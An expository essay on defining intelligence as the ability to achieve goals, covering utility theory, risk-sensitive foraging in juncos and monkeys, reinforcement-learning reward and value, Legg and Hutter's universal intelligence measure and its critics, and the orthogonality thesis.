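# Intelligence as achieving goals, and the utility functions of evolved animals and learning machines

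## What are goals, utility functions, fitness and rewards?

Researchers in artificial intelligence, economics and biology often describe intelligence as the ability to find good ways of achieving goals. This description applies to both crows and chess programs, but it doesn't specify where their goals come from. In animals, natural selection produced drives such as hunger and the avoidance of pain. In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which programs improve by trial and error, a human designer supplies a rule that scores what the program does. Comparing animals with these programs requires four quantities: fitness, utility, reward and value. Writers in different fields sometimes use one of these words to mean another. A goal, defined broadly enough for all these fields, is an outcome, or a ranking of outcomes, by which someone judges an agent's success.

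An experiment with yellow-eyed juncos, a kind of American sparrow, helps to distinguish goals, utility functions, fitness and rewards. Kacelnik and Bateson (1996) describe it in *Risky Theories*, a review of how animals respond to unpredictable food. Each bird chose between two feeding stations. One gave four millet seeds on every visit, and the other gave either one seed or seven, with equal chances. Both averaged four seeds a visit, so a bird that cared only about the average would have no preference. But the juncos preferred the constant station at 19°C and the variable one at 1°C.

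### Agent and environment

An agent is anything that observes and acts, and its environment is everything it observes and acts on. The two form a loop. The junco sees two dishes, flies to one, finds some number of seeds there, and chooses again. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the agent's side of this loop. The agent keeps an internal state, a running summary of what it has observed, and updates it after each new observation. It then applies its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to that state. Choosing the constant station when warm and the variable station when cold is a policy. In questions about hunger, a bird's body counts as part of its environment, because the bird senses its own temperature and fat reserves and changes them by eating.

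A history is the sequence of an agent's observations and actions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) defines a goal as a preference among histories, or more exactly among probability distributions over histories, because the agent can seldom be sure which history will occur. This definition doesn't refer to the environment, which only limits the histories an agent can bring about. Two juncos with the same goal may therefore need different policies in different woods.

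### Preference and utility

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the preferred option has the higher expected number. If every outcome is certain, only the order of the numbers matters. For a bird that prefers more seeds to fewer, the utilities of one, four and seven seeds could be 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 300. In gambles, the spacing between the numbers also matters. With 1, 2 and 3, an even chance of one seed or seven has an expected utility of 2, the same as four seeds for certain. With 1, 2 and 300, the gamble has an expected utility of 150.5, so the bird prefers it to four seeds.

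In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved under what conditions a chooser's preferences pin down numbers of this more demanding kind. There are four conditions, or axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out formally. In plain words:

- **Completeness:** of any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** a chooser who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
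- **Independence:** a chooser who ranks A at least as high as B keeps to that ranking when the same third option C replaces each of them with the same probability.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, there is some probability at which a gamble on A or C is exactly as good as B.

By the theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that the chooser always ranks options by their expected utility. For a gamble with outcomes *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on, and probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, that is

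EU = *p*₁*u*(*o*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*o*₂) + …

Continuity also provides the method of measurement. Let one seed have utility 0 and seven seeds utility 1. An experimenter offers the junco four seeds for certain against a gamble on seven seeds or one, and varies the chance of seven until the bird takes both options equally often. Suppose that on a warm day this happens when the chance of seven is 3/4. Then

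*u*(4 seeds) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75.

If the bird were indifferent between four seeds and the gamble at a 1/4 chance of winning on a cold day, four seeds would have utility 0.25. These indifference points are invented, but the real experiment limits what they could be. An even gamble has expected utility 0.5 on this scale. If the juncos' choices obey the axioms, four seeds were worth more than 0.5 to them at 19°C and less than 0.5 at 1°C.

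One can describe this as two utility functions, or as a single function over finer outcomes, in which four seeds on a freezing day and four seeds on a mild one are different outcomes. The second description is tidier, but the more circumstances an outcome includes, the fewer patterns of choice can conflict with the axioms.

Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, made such measurements on two monkeys, with juice in place of seeds. They kept the odds even and adjusted the certain amount instead. On one day of testing, 0.76 millilitres for certain matched an even gamble between 0.1 and 1.2 millilitres. If the utilities of 0.1 and 1.2 millilitres are set at 0 and 1, the utility of 0.76 millilitres is 0.5. The experimenters then used 0.76 millilitres as a prize in two further gambles to find the amounts with utilities 0.25 and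 0.75, and repeated the process until they had enough points for a curve. The monkeys favoured gambles when the amounts were small and avoided them when the amounts were large. The curve also predicted how they would value twelve gambles that the experimenters had not used to construct it.

The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 turns 0, 0.75 and 1 into 1, 4 and 5, and the new numbers describe the same choices, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. A utility of zero therefore does not mean that an outcome is worthless, and comparing two birds' utility functions cannot show which bird wants a seed more.

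Nor does every chooser have a utility function in this sense. People break the independence axiom in a well-known case that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Now let those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option. What remains is 34 tickets for $2,400 against 33 tickets for $2,500, and many of the same people switch to the $2,500. Their first choice implies that

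0.34*u*($2,400) > 0.33*u*($2,500) + 0.01*u*($0),

and their second choice implies the reverse. No assignment of utilities to these sums of money fits both. Many of those who choose this way see nothing irrational in it: giving up a certain $2,400 feels different from slightly lengthening odds that were long already.

### Choice and pleasure

The word "utility" is older than the theorem and used to mean something else. Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, and the utilitarians after him used it to mean a measure of pleasure or happiness, with pain counting against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, decision theorists today typically use it to mean a measure of preference. In this modern sense, saying that four seeds have utility 0.75 summarises what the bird chooses. It doesn't imply that the bird enjoys four seeds three quarters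 as much as seven, or that its brain contains the number 0.75. A junco with a fixed habit of turning left in the cold and right in the warm might make the same choices between the two stations without comparing them.

Several philosophers object to using the theorem as a theory of mind. They argue that an agent whose preferences can be represented by a utility function does not necessarily have one, because the same preferences also fit rival descriptions in which the agent has incoherent beliefs and fails to maximise expected utility. Defenders can reply that having a utility function just means having the corresponding preferences, but they must then show why this description explains more than its rivals do.

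Preference has a similar double meaning. Most philosophers take it to be a judgement that explains choices, while a tradition in economics identifies it with the choices themselves. An experimenter studying juncos can observe only their choices. These almost automatically satisfy completeness, because the bird has to choose one of the options.

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, still uses "utility" in the older sense of something felt, and argues that pleasure evolved as an internal system for evaluating options. In 1997, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues had proposed calling the feeling "experienced utility" and whatever guides choice "decision utility".

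The monkey experiments provide some evidence that the brain contains something that matches decision utility. Stauffer and colleagues recorded from 83 neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger with a role in learning from rewards. They gave the animals 0.15 millilitres more juice than the average of the gamble at three places along the utility curve. The neurons responded most strongly to this surplus where the curve was steepest, where an extra drop of juice added the most utility. Responses to a shortfall of the same size showed no reliable pattern of this kind across the whole group of neurons. So a brain signal can follow a utility function that the experimenters worked out from choices alone. The study did not measure pleasure.

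### Fitness

The theorem does not explain why four seeds should be worth less to a bird in the cold. Biologists look for the reason in fitness, the measure of reproductive success that natural selection favours. Its exact form depends on the kind of risk. Food matters to fitness only as a means of producing offspring, so Robson calls food an intermediate good and offspring the final good.

The standard explanation is a model that David Stephens published in 1981. A small bird must store enough energy by nightfall to survive until morning. Suppose it has time for one more visit. If it needs three more seeds, it is certain to survive by visiting the constant station and has an even chance at the variable one. If it needs six, it will die if it visits the constant station but still has an even chance at the variable one. Both stations give four seeds on average, but the bird's chance of surviving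 the night is not proportional to the number of seeds. Cold weather raises the amount the bird needs, so it can change which station is the better choice.

Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, tested this idea on four birds of a related species. A 19-gram junco kept at 10°C ate about 765 millet seeds a day to hold its weight. Caraco withheld food for part of the day, then fed the birds at a rate above or below what they needed to make up the shortfall. When the rate was high enough, they showed a significant preference for the constant reward in 26 of 34 tests. When it was too low, they preferred the variable reward in 19 of 20.

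Kacelnik and Bateson point out a flaw in the method. To control the birds' intake, the experimenters made each pause proportional to the number of seeds the bird had just received, so the variable station varied in waiting time as well as in amount. The later experiment at 1°C and 19°C avoided this problem by changing the temperature instead of the feeding. But across 59 studies, animals facing variable amounts were mostly risk-averse and sometimes indifferent, and only some studies found that their energy budget made a difference. When the delay before food varied, animals consistently preferred the variable option. Kacelnik and Bateson conclude that no single theory accounts for all of this. So the choice that would raise fitness is only a fair first guess at what an animal will do.

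### Reward, return and value

Now suppose an engineer wants to build an artificial junco. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number called the reward at each step and learns from it. The reward function is the rule that determines the reward for each situation or action. An obvious reward function here gives one point for every seed.

The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time, and for this it needs a way of comparing early rewards with late ones. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step that it lies in the future. The sum of the discounted rewards is the return:

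*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Suppose the artificial bird can eat four seeds at once, or fly for two steps without food and then eat seven. With γ = 0.9, the nearby seeds give a return of 4 and the distant ones give 0.81 × 7 = 5.67, so the bird does better to fly. With γ = 0.7, the return from the distant seeds falls to 0.49 × 7 = 3.43, and the bird does better to stay.

A discount factor γ below 1 keeps the return finite when the task has no end. Murphy also interprets it more concretely, as an assumption that the interaction will end at the next step with probability 1 − γ. For a foraging bird with γ = 0.9, that is like a one-in-ten chance at every step that a hawk ends its foraging.

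The value function is the agent's learned estimate of the return it can expect from each situation, given how it behaves. Once the bird with γ = 0.9 knows the route, the value is 5.67 at the start of the flight, 6.3 one step later and 7 on arrival, although the reward is zero until it eats. The agent can therefore use value during the flight to recognize that it is on a good path, which it could not do from the reward alone.

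A high return can also require giving up reward now. In an experiment that Robson describes, great tits had to choose between two feeding options with unknown chances of success. The birds accepted less food in the short run to learn which option was better, and their payoff came within 5 percent of the theoretical maximum.

Maximising expected return is a special case of maximising expected utility, with the return as the utility of a whole history. But if the engineer's artificial junco earned a point per seed, it would not behave like the real one. The constant station yields 4 points a visit and the variable one averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4, so the machine would be indifferent between them at any temperature. To reproduce the real bird's switch, the engineer would have to reward something else, such as being alive in the morning.

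Bowling and colleagues distinguish rewards that express the agent's own preferences from rewards that express those of a designer who wants the agent to pursue them. The real junco has no designer, and nobody gives it points. Whether the preferences are the agent's or a designer's, the four axioms alone do not guarantee that a reward based only on the latest step can express them. That requires a fifth axiom, about time.

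| Quantity | What it is a number for | Who or what sets it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The reproductive success of a heritable trait, such as a way of choosing between feeding stations | Survival and breeding in a particular environment; nobody chooses it | Over generations, as the environment and the rest of the population change |
| Utility (choice-based) | An outcome, relative to other outcomes | The agent's preferences; an observer infers the numbers from choices and picks the zero and the unit | Whenever preferences change; for juncos, between a warm day and a cold one |
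| Reward | A single step of experience | In a machine, the designer's reward function; in an animal, the nearest counterpart is a signal in an evolved nervous system | The number at every step; the rule behind it when a designer rewrites it or, in animals, as the species evolves |
| Value | A situation, as the return to expect from there on | The agent's own learning from past rewards | Over repeated trials, as the agent gains experience |

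## Why define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals?

A utility function or a reward function ranks outcomes. Many researchers use "intelligence" to mean an agent's ability to bring about the highest-ranked outcomes, which is separate from the ranking itself. For example, two juncos may want seeds equally, but only one of them works out how to open a feeder. Psychologists used this idea before computers existed to decide which of an animal's movements come from a mind.

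### A fixed end and varying means

William James (1890), in *The Principles of Psychology*, compared Romeo with iron filings. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never travel round its edge. If a wall stands between Romeo and Juliet, he climbs it or finds some other way to her. The filings follow a fixed path that reaches the magnet only by accident, whereas Romeo has a fixed end and can take any number of paths to it. James drew the same contrast between air bubbles, which rise under an upturned jar of water and stay lodged there, and a frog in need of air, which searches about, swims back down and comes up outside the rim. He described what Romeo and the frog do as "the fixed end, the varying means", and took the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means, as the mark of a mind.

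In judging intelligence, how an agent chooses its means matters more than whether the result is useful. When a cinder enters someone's eye, the lid closes and tears wash it out. A person who trips throws out both hands, and a traveller who hears the conductor's call runs for the train. As James noted, all these acts suit their purpose, so an observer who looked only at suitability could not tell that running for the train is deliberate and the others are involuntary. A reflex such as the closing eyelid is a policy that gives the same response to the same stimulus, regardless of whether earlier attempts worked. To find better ways of reaching an end, an agent must notice that the old way has failed and try something else. An observer can therefore test for intelligence by blocking the usual route to a goal and seeing whether the agent tries another.

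Physiologists of James's time did this to frogs. If acid touches the right knee of a headless frog, the right foot wipes it off. If that foot is cut off, the frog often uses the left one. Pflüger and Lewes, whom James discusses, argued that a mere mechanism would only have waved the stump, just as the trigger for one barrel of a shotgun does not fire the other barrel when the first is empty. Goltz found that frogs without cerebral hemispheres could still escape from under a glass bell in water. James reported these arguments without judging whether they were sound.

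They do show that his test allows for degrees. The headless frog has another leg to try and very little else, and James himself likened the regularity of its movements to a jumping-jack's. Comparing two agents thus means asking in how many different situations each can find a way. (One could put the same question to natural selection, which produced wings separately in insects, birds and bats, if it has an end at all.)

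### From seventy definitions to one

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes the body's contribution. A falcon catches more pigeons than a crow, but much of the difference comes from its wings and talons. McCarthy added that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence of varying kinds and degrees.

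His definition is one of the 70-odd that Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*. They found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an agent that interacts with an environment, it has to do with the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features to define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

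The collection was not a poll, and many of its definitions don't mention goals. The psychologist Lewis Terman equated intelligence with abstract thinking, V. A. C. Henmon with knowledge and the capacity for it, and Edwin Boring with whatever intelligence tests measure. In *Universal Intelligence*, a longer paper from the same year, Legg and Hutter (2007) respond to such definitions by arguing that reasoning, planning and learning all help an agent succeed. They treat intelligence as the effect of these capacities, and perhaps of others that humans lack. This makes it possible to assess an octopus or a program without first deciding which faculties it must have. They allow that an agent with no goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe this.

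There is no clear right answer to whether this is a good definition. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: a definition should stay close to ordinary usage, be exact, be fruitful for science and be simple. Defining intelligence as one's time over 100 metres, for example, would be exact but far from ordinary usage. By these criteria, defining intelligence as success at goals has an advantage over listing faculties, since words like "understanding" need defining as much as "intelligence" does. But someone still has to specify which goals count and how to add up success at different ones.

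Like Romeo's wall, "a wide range of environments" tests whether an agent can change its behavior to reach its goal. In a game that Legg and Hutter describe, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no policy beats always guessing one. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, a player who keeps guessing one wins only 18% of the games, while a player who keeps count and switches to two soon wins about 81%. With fair coins, both players would win about half the time, so their results wouldn't show which of them could learn.

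Using many environments also reduces the influence of luck. In another of their games, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" The player gets the note only by answering yes. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player says yes. But the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13, so a dim player who has missed the pattern may say no and live. The definition therefore uses the expected success of a way of acting, averaged over many situations. Legg and Hutter also reject survival and number of offspring as measures of success, since by those measures bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

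### The formula

Legg and Hutter turned their sentence into an equation, which gives each agent a single score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*

The symbols have these meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, which the formula represents entirely by its policy. What goes on inside the agent makes no difference.
- μ (mu) is one environment, including the rule that determines when the agent receives reward.
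- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and that pay out no more than 1 in total reward. They may contain chance events, as long as a program can calculate the probabilities.
- *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected return in that environment: the total reward it collects, averaged over chance. Because the total cannot exceed 1, the formula needs no discount factor.
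- *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, since a short loop can print it. A long string of random digits has a high one.
- Υ (upsilon) is the score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter chose to favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Nearly everyone who is asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, and its next number is 58. An agent that habitually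 expected continuations like 58 would do badly in most of the environments to which the measure gives much weight.

In Legg and Hutter's definition, the goal is part of the environment, μ. A maze with a reward at the exit and the same maze with a reward at the centre are two different environments, and an agent with a high score must do well in both. Legg and Hutter concede that it would be more accurate to separate the environment from a "goal system" that interprets it, because in humans a signal such as pain arises inside the person, but they combine the two for convenience. They could not let the agent control its own reward, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs.

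A toy version with only three environments shows how the sum works. One agent is a specialist and the other a generalist.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's return | Generalist's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.8 |

The specialist scores 1/4 × 1 = 0.25. The generalist scores 1/4 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.8 + 1/32 × 0.8 = 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.275, which is slightly higher.

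Legg and Hutter's example of a specialized system is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. They rank Deep Blue below a very crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, follows the table nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. This learner can barely play chess, but it picks up simple regularities in almost any environment.

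The crude learner also has an obvious weakness, which is that it looks only at the next reward. On a playground slide, for example, an agent at the bottom in step *k* can rest, for a reward of 2^(−*k*) ÷ 16, or climb, for no reward. From the top it always slides down in the next step and receives 2^(−(*k*+1)). Climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice, but the crude learner stays at the bottom unless one of its random actions sends it up. An agent that adds its estimates of the next two rewards will climb, and in general it scores higher. So the measure favours learning and foresight, although neither word appears in its definition.

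AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its history so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate the complexity *K* of every environment. For the same reason, researchers can only estimate an agent's score.

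### Which computer measures the complexity?

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so *K* is always relative to some reference machine, a computer able to run any program. Suppose that in the toy example a different reference machine takes 1 bit to describe environment A instead of 2, and B and C are unchanged. The weight of A rises from 1/4 to 1/2. The specialist now scores 0.5, and the generalist 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.425. The specialist now counts as more intelligent than the generalist, even though neither agent has changed.

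A theorem about Kolmogorov complexity limits how much *K* depends on the choice of machine. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translation program first, so changing the machine alters *K* by at most the length of that program, however complex the environment. But the weights depend exponentially on *K*, so a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024, and different environments can shift by different amounts. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that the ranking of agents could change with the machine, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

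Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how badly AIXI can behave when the reference machine is chosen badly. They start from any computable policy, such as that of a robot that never moves. They then construct an environment that behaves like a mixture of all the ordinary ones while the agent follows this policy, but gives no reward once the agent departs from it. Suppose the reference machine gives this trap 99% of the weight and the ordinary environments share the other 1%. An AIXI agent using that machine expects a return of at most 0.01 from moving, because it is 99% sure of getting nothing. If it expects more than that from standing still, it stands still. It never discovers its mistake, because everything it observes while motionless fits the trap and the ordinary environments equally well.

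Depending on the machine, then, the motionless robot can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and an AIXI designed for a different machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". They also describe a machine that scrambles the agent's actions with random bits throughout a fixed lifetime, so the rewards do not depend on what the agent does and all agents are equally intelligent by this measure.

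Leike and Hutter prove that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. For any foolish policy, some environment gives lower rewards to any agent that acts more sensibly. Ranking agents by this comparison would avoid the weights and give the same result on every machine, but it could not place any agent above another.

This problem is less severe for prediction. A program that predicts a sequence sees the true next symbol whether or not its guess was right, so a bad starting assumption causes only a limited number of errors. An agent, however, learns nothing about the actions it avoids. Exploring more can help AIXI escape such traps, but it doesn't determine which machine should be used for scoring.

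The usual reply is to rule out contrived machines. Leike and Hutter themselves call the scrambling machine unnatural. Legg and Veness (2011) had already tried this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They chose BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, added an instruction for random events, and generated environments by writing programs at random. Short programs turn up more often than long ones, so simpler environments get more weight without a separate weighting step. An agent's estimated score is its average reward over the sample, on a scale where an agent that acts at random gets zero. Legg and Veness report that minor changes to the machine left their results qualitatively the same.

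That is reassuring only about small changes to one machine. They point out that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour agents that are good with lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour agents that are good with logical rules. They also consider a far more complex machine modelled on the real world, which would weight each challenge by its real-world likelihood. Using such a machine would make the measure less universal. This may matter little for comparing juncos with crows, since a biologist has to decide anyway which tasks a bird could reasonably face.

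*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds an objection to the weights that applies whichever machine is used. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. This is partly unavoidable, because any rule that divides a finite total weight among infinitely many environments must give nearly all of it to some finite group. The paper proposes a different way of comparing agents, which is even harder to compute.

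### Does a thermostat have a goal?

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees seems to have a little intelligence. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, took up this problem in a 2016 essay. According to Andy Matuschak's notes, *Rich Sutton*, Sutton began with McCarthy's definition and asked how anyone can tell whether a thing has a goal.

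Sutton took his answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. When we treat something as having goals, we take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which is justified when it helps us understand what the thing does. Someone living in a house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the room warm, while a technician repairing it does better to think about switches and wiring. For Sutton, a system is goal-seeking when it is more useful to understand it through its outcomes than through its mechanism, so having a goal depends on the observer as well as the system.

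A goal can depend on the observer without making intelligence a matter of taste, because which description best predicts behaviour is a matter of fact. A frog trapped under an upturned jar of water will swim down and around the rim to reach the air, so "it is trying to reach the air" predicts its movements better than "it moves upwards".

The thermostat has little intelligence by James's test, because its means are fixed as well as its end. If the boiler breaks down, the thermostat keeps signalling for heat, much as the filings keep pressing against the card. A person in the same room would light a fire or put on a coat. So even if we say the thermostat has a goal, it has almost no ability to pursue that goal in new circumstances.

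The formula avoids the problem differently. The environment supplies the reward, so the definition does not depend on what the agent wants. That works for a program built to collect reward. It is harder to apply to an animal, as Legg and Hutter recognise, because an experimenter cannot explain the goal to a rat and has to convey it by handing out food. A rat may then do poorly because it could not solve the task, because it never learnt what the task was, or because it was not hungry. An agent that pursues its own goal brilliantly but is indifferent to the examiner's rewards will get a low score.

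### Practice and thinking time

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because it can come from practice or from knowledge that a programmer has built in. Suppose two programs win nine games in ten at some new game, one after ten practice games and the other after ten million. They are equally skilled, but most people would call the faster learner more intelligent. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system gains new skill, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. He designed a set of puzzles on this principle, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. A high score measures intelligence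 in Chollet's sense only if we also know how much practice went into it.

Legg and Hutter had made much the same distinction twelve years earlier. They wrote that handling a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience, and that solving it in the very long run may require only trying everything. Their formula does penalise slow learning within an environment. In one of their examples, the reward for choosing a different action from last time is 1/2 in the first step, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. An agent that learns the rule only in time for the sixth step can collect at most 1/32 from then on.

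The formula ignores earlier learning, and this is where the two definitions really disagree. As an extreme case, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes as intelligent in conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. By Chollet's standard, the table has learnt nothing. Legg and Hutter answer that they do not care, because a machine that succeeds in a huge range of environments has the ability they set out to define, however absurd its construction. One can accept this for machines that people want to use, but it is harder to accept if the purpose is to explain how an animal copes with something that neither it nor its ancestors ever met.

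In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) treats the speed of acquiring skills as a dimension separate from intelligence, so a system can be highly intelligent and still learn slowly. This neatly keeps both quantities, but it doesn't address Chollet's claim about which one should be called intelligence.

Pei Wang, another AI researcher, defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Animals always live under these conditions. A junco, for example, can't search the whole wood before choosing where to feed, or think about the choice until dark.

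Legg and Hutter reply that the extra clause is either superfluous or wrong. If limits on computing are a fact of nature, every real agent already works within them, so the definition need not mention them. If they are not, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be strange to deny that machines that used it were intelligent. People also don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, people would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. Legg and Hutter say that efficiency does matter to engineers, but as the ratio of a system's intelligence to the computing it uses.

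The reply deals with knowledge better than with time. An agent in Legg and Hutter's framework starts without knowing which environment it is in, so the test already includes insufficient knowledge. But agent and environment take turns, and the environment doesn't change while the agent is thinking. A bird that deliberated for an hour would score the same as one that made the same choice at once. To represent a hawk that keeps moving during that hour, one would have to count the hour as many turns in which the bird did nothing. With that correction, slow thinking reduces reward like any other mistake, and Wang's clause does become superfluous for agents whose environment changes while they think. Legg and Hutter would still consider AIXI the most intelligent agent conceivable, whereas by Wang's definition it is hardly an example of intelligence at all, because it never runs short of computing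 power.

### Definitions without goals

Recent work on image and text generators has led some authors to define intelligence without goals. Ng observes that a program that produces pictures often has no clear environment, goal or reward. He instead defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more of them. For example, a program is ε-intelligent for the concept of drawings in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli if no judge from a chosen panel can tell its drawings from genuine ones, within a tolerance ε (epsilon). The concept can also be much more abstract, such as "conveyance for human transport", where one might be given a horse as an example and come up with a car.

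Ng treats the older definition as a special case of his own, in which the concept is "behaviour that earns the most reward in this environment" and the reward signal replaces the judges. But the older definition can also include Ng's, because a picture generator can be described as facing an environment that shows it some drawings and rewards it according to the judges' verdict. Neither definition is clearly more general, so the choice between them has to rest on what each one includes. Ng accepts that his covers a species that produces offspring and a company that keeps making goods under the same brand. It also requires no learning, so a program with all its settings frozen qualifies for any concept it already handles well. An eyelid that reliably produces one more example of "closing in time" would qualify too, which removes James's distinction.

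Chen compares six kinds of definition, including those based on test scores, reward and learning efficiency, and thinks most highly of those that equate intelligence with prediction. But he finds that they do not explain how predictions lead to behaviour or to any benefit. He therefore proposes defining intelligence as the ability both to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions.

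The second half reintroduces goals, because an outcome can only be a benefit if outcomes are ranked. Ma and Narayanan (2026) explain in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that prediction alone is not enough. A purely predictive model captures which patterns follow which others but doesn't rank them as better or worse, and an agent without such a ranking has no reason to move towards one state rather than another. They list motivation as one of four properties that make up intelligence, alongside prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They also broadly agree with David Silver and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that maximising a rich enough reward is all that intelligence requires.

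### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

Defining intelligence as skill at achieving goals seems to leave open which goals are worth achieving. Many people would object that choosing goals well is part of being intelligent, and that someone who devoted great ingenuity to counting blades of grass would lack that part. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues instead that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal, a view he calls the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a step towards something else, which would make it an instrumental goal.

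Much of what people admire as a good choice of goals concerns instrumental ones. A student who wants to cure malaria and decides to learn statistics first has chosen well. That choice counts fully as intelligent under the achievement definition, so the dispute is only about ultimate goals. Climbing the slide is a smaller example of an instrumental goal, since the climb itself brings no reward. James Albus, an engineer whose definition Legg and Hutter consider especially close to theirs, describes success as achieving subgoals that support a system's ultimate goal.

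The test that Legg and Veness built shows concretely what it would mean for intelligence to be independent of goals. The first bit of each program determines whether to reverse the sign of all the rewards, and they run each program both ways, so whatever earns an agent 100 points in one run loses it 100 points in the other. A good agent has to be able to seek or avoid any outcome using the same methods of learning and planning. David Hume made a related point about people in the eighteenth century, that reason finds the means to ends supplied by the passions.

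One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is truly valuable and then want it. This assumes that there are truths about value and that knowing them is enough to motivate any agent. Defenders of the thesis can accept the first assumption and reject the second. For example, a person may fully understand why others find a piece of music beautiful and still have no wish to hear it.

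Other critics could start from a different definition. In Legg and Hutter's collection, Hideyuki Nakashima describes intelligence as the ability to process information properly in a complex environment, where the system acquires the criteria for what is proper as it goes along instead of being given them beforehand. On this view, an agent that only serves a fixed goal lacks something essential. Ma and Narayanan disagree. They argue that the ability to create new goals is a human trait that people mistake for a condition of intelligence, and that an uncaring algorithm that does only as instructed could be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively. They imagine a language model whose human partner tells it to earn a certain sum of money online by a deadline. The model has to work out everything else itself. It sells code fixes or small programs, compares how much each line of work earns,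 and shifts its effort accordingly.

Part of this dispute is about words. Defining intelligence as success at given goals nearly commits one to Bostrom's thesis, while adopting Nakashima's definition nearly commits one to denying it. But no definition can settle which combinations of ability and goal can exist, or which ones actually come about. Some combinations are impossible or unstable. A thermostat cannot have the goal of proving theorems, because nothing in it could represent a theorem. An agent whose final goal was to become stupid would lose its intelligence if it succeeded.

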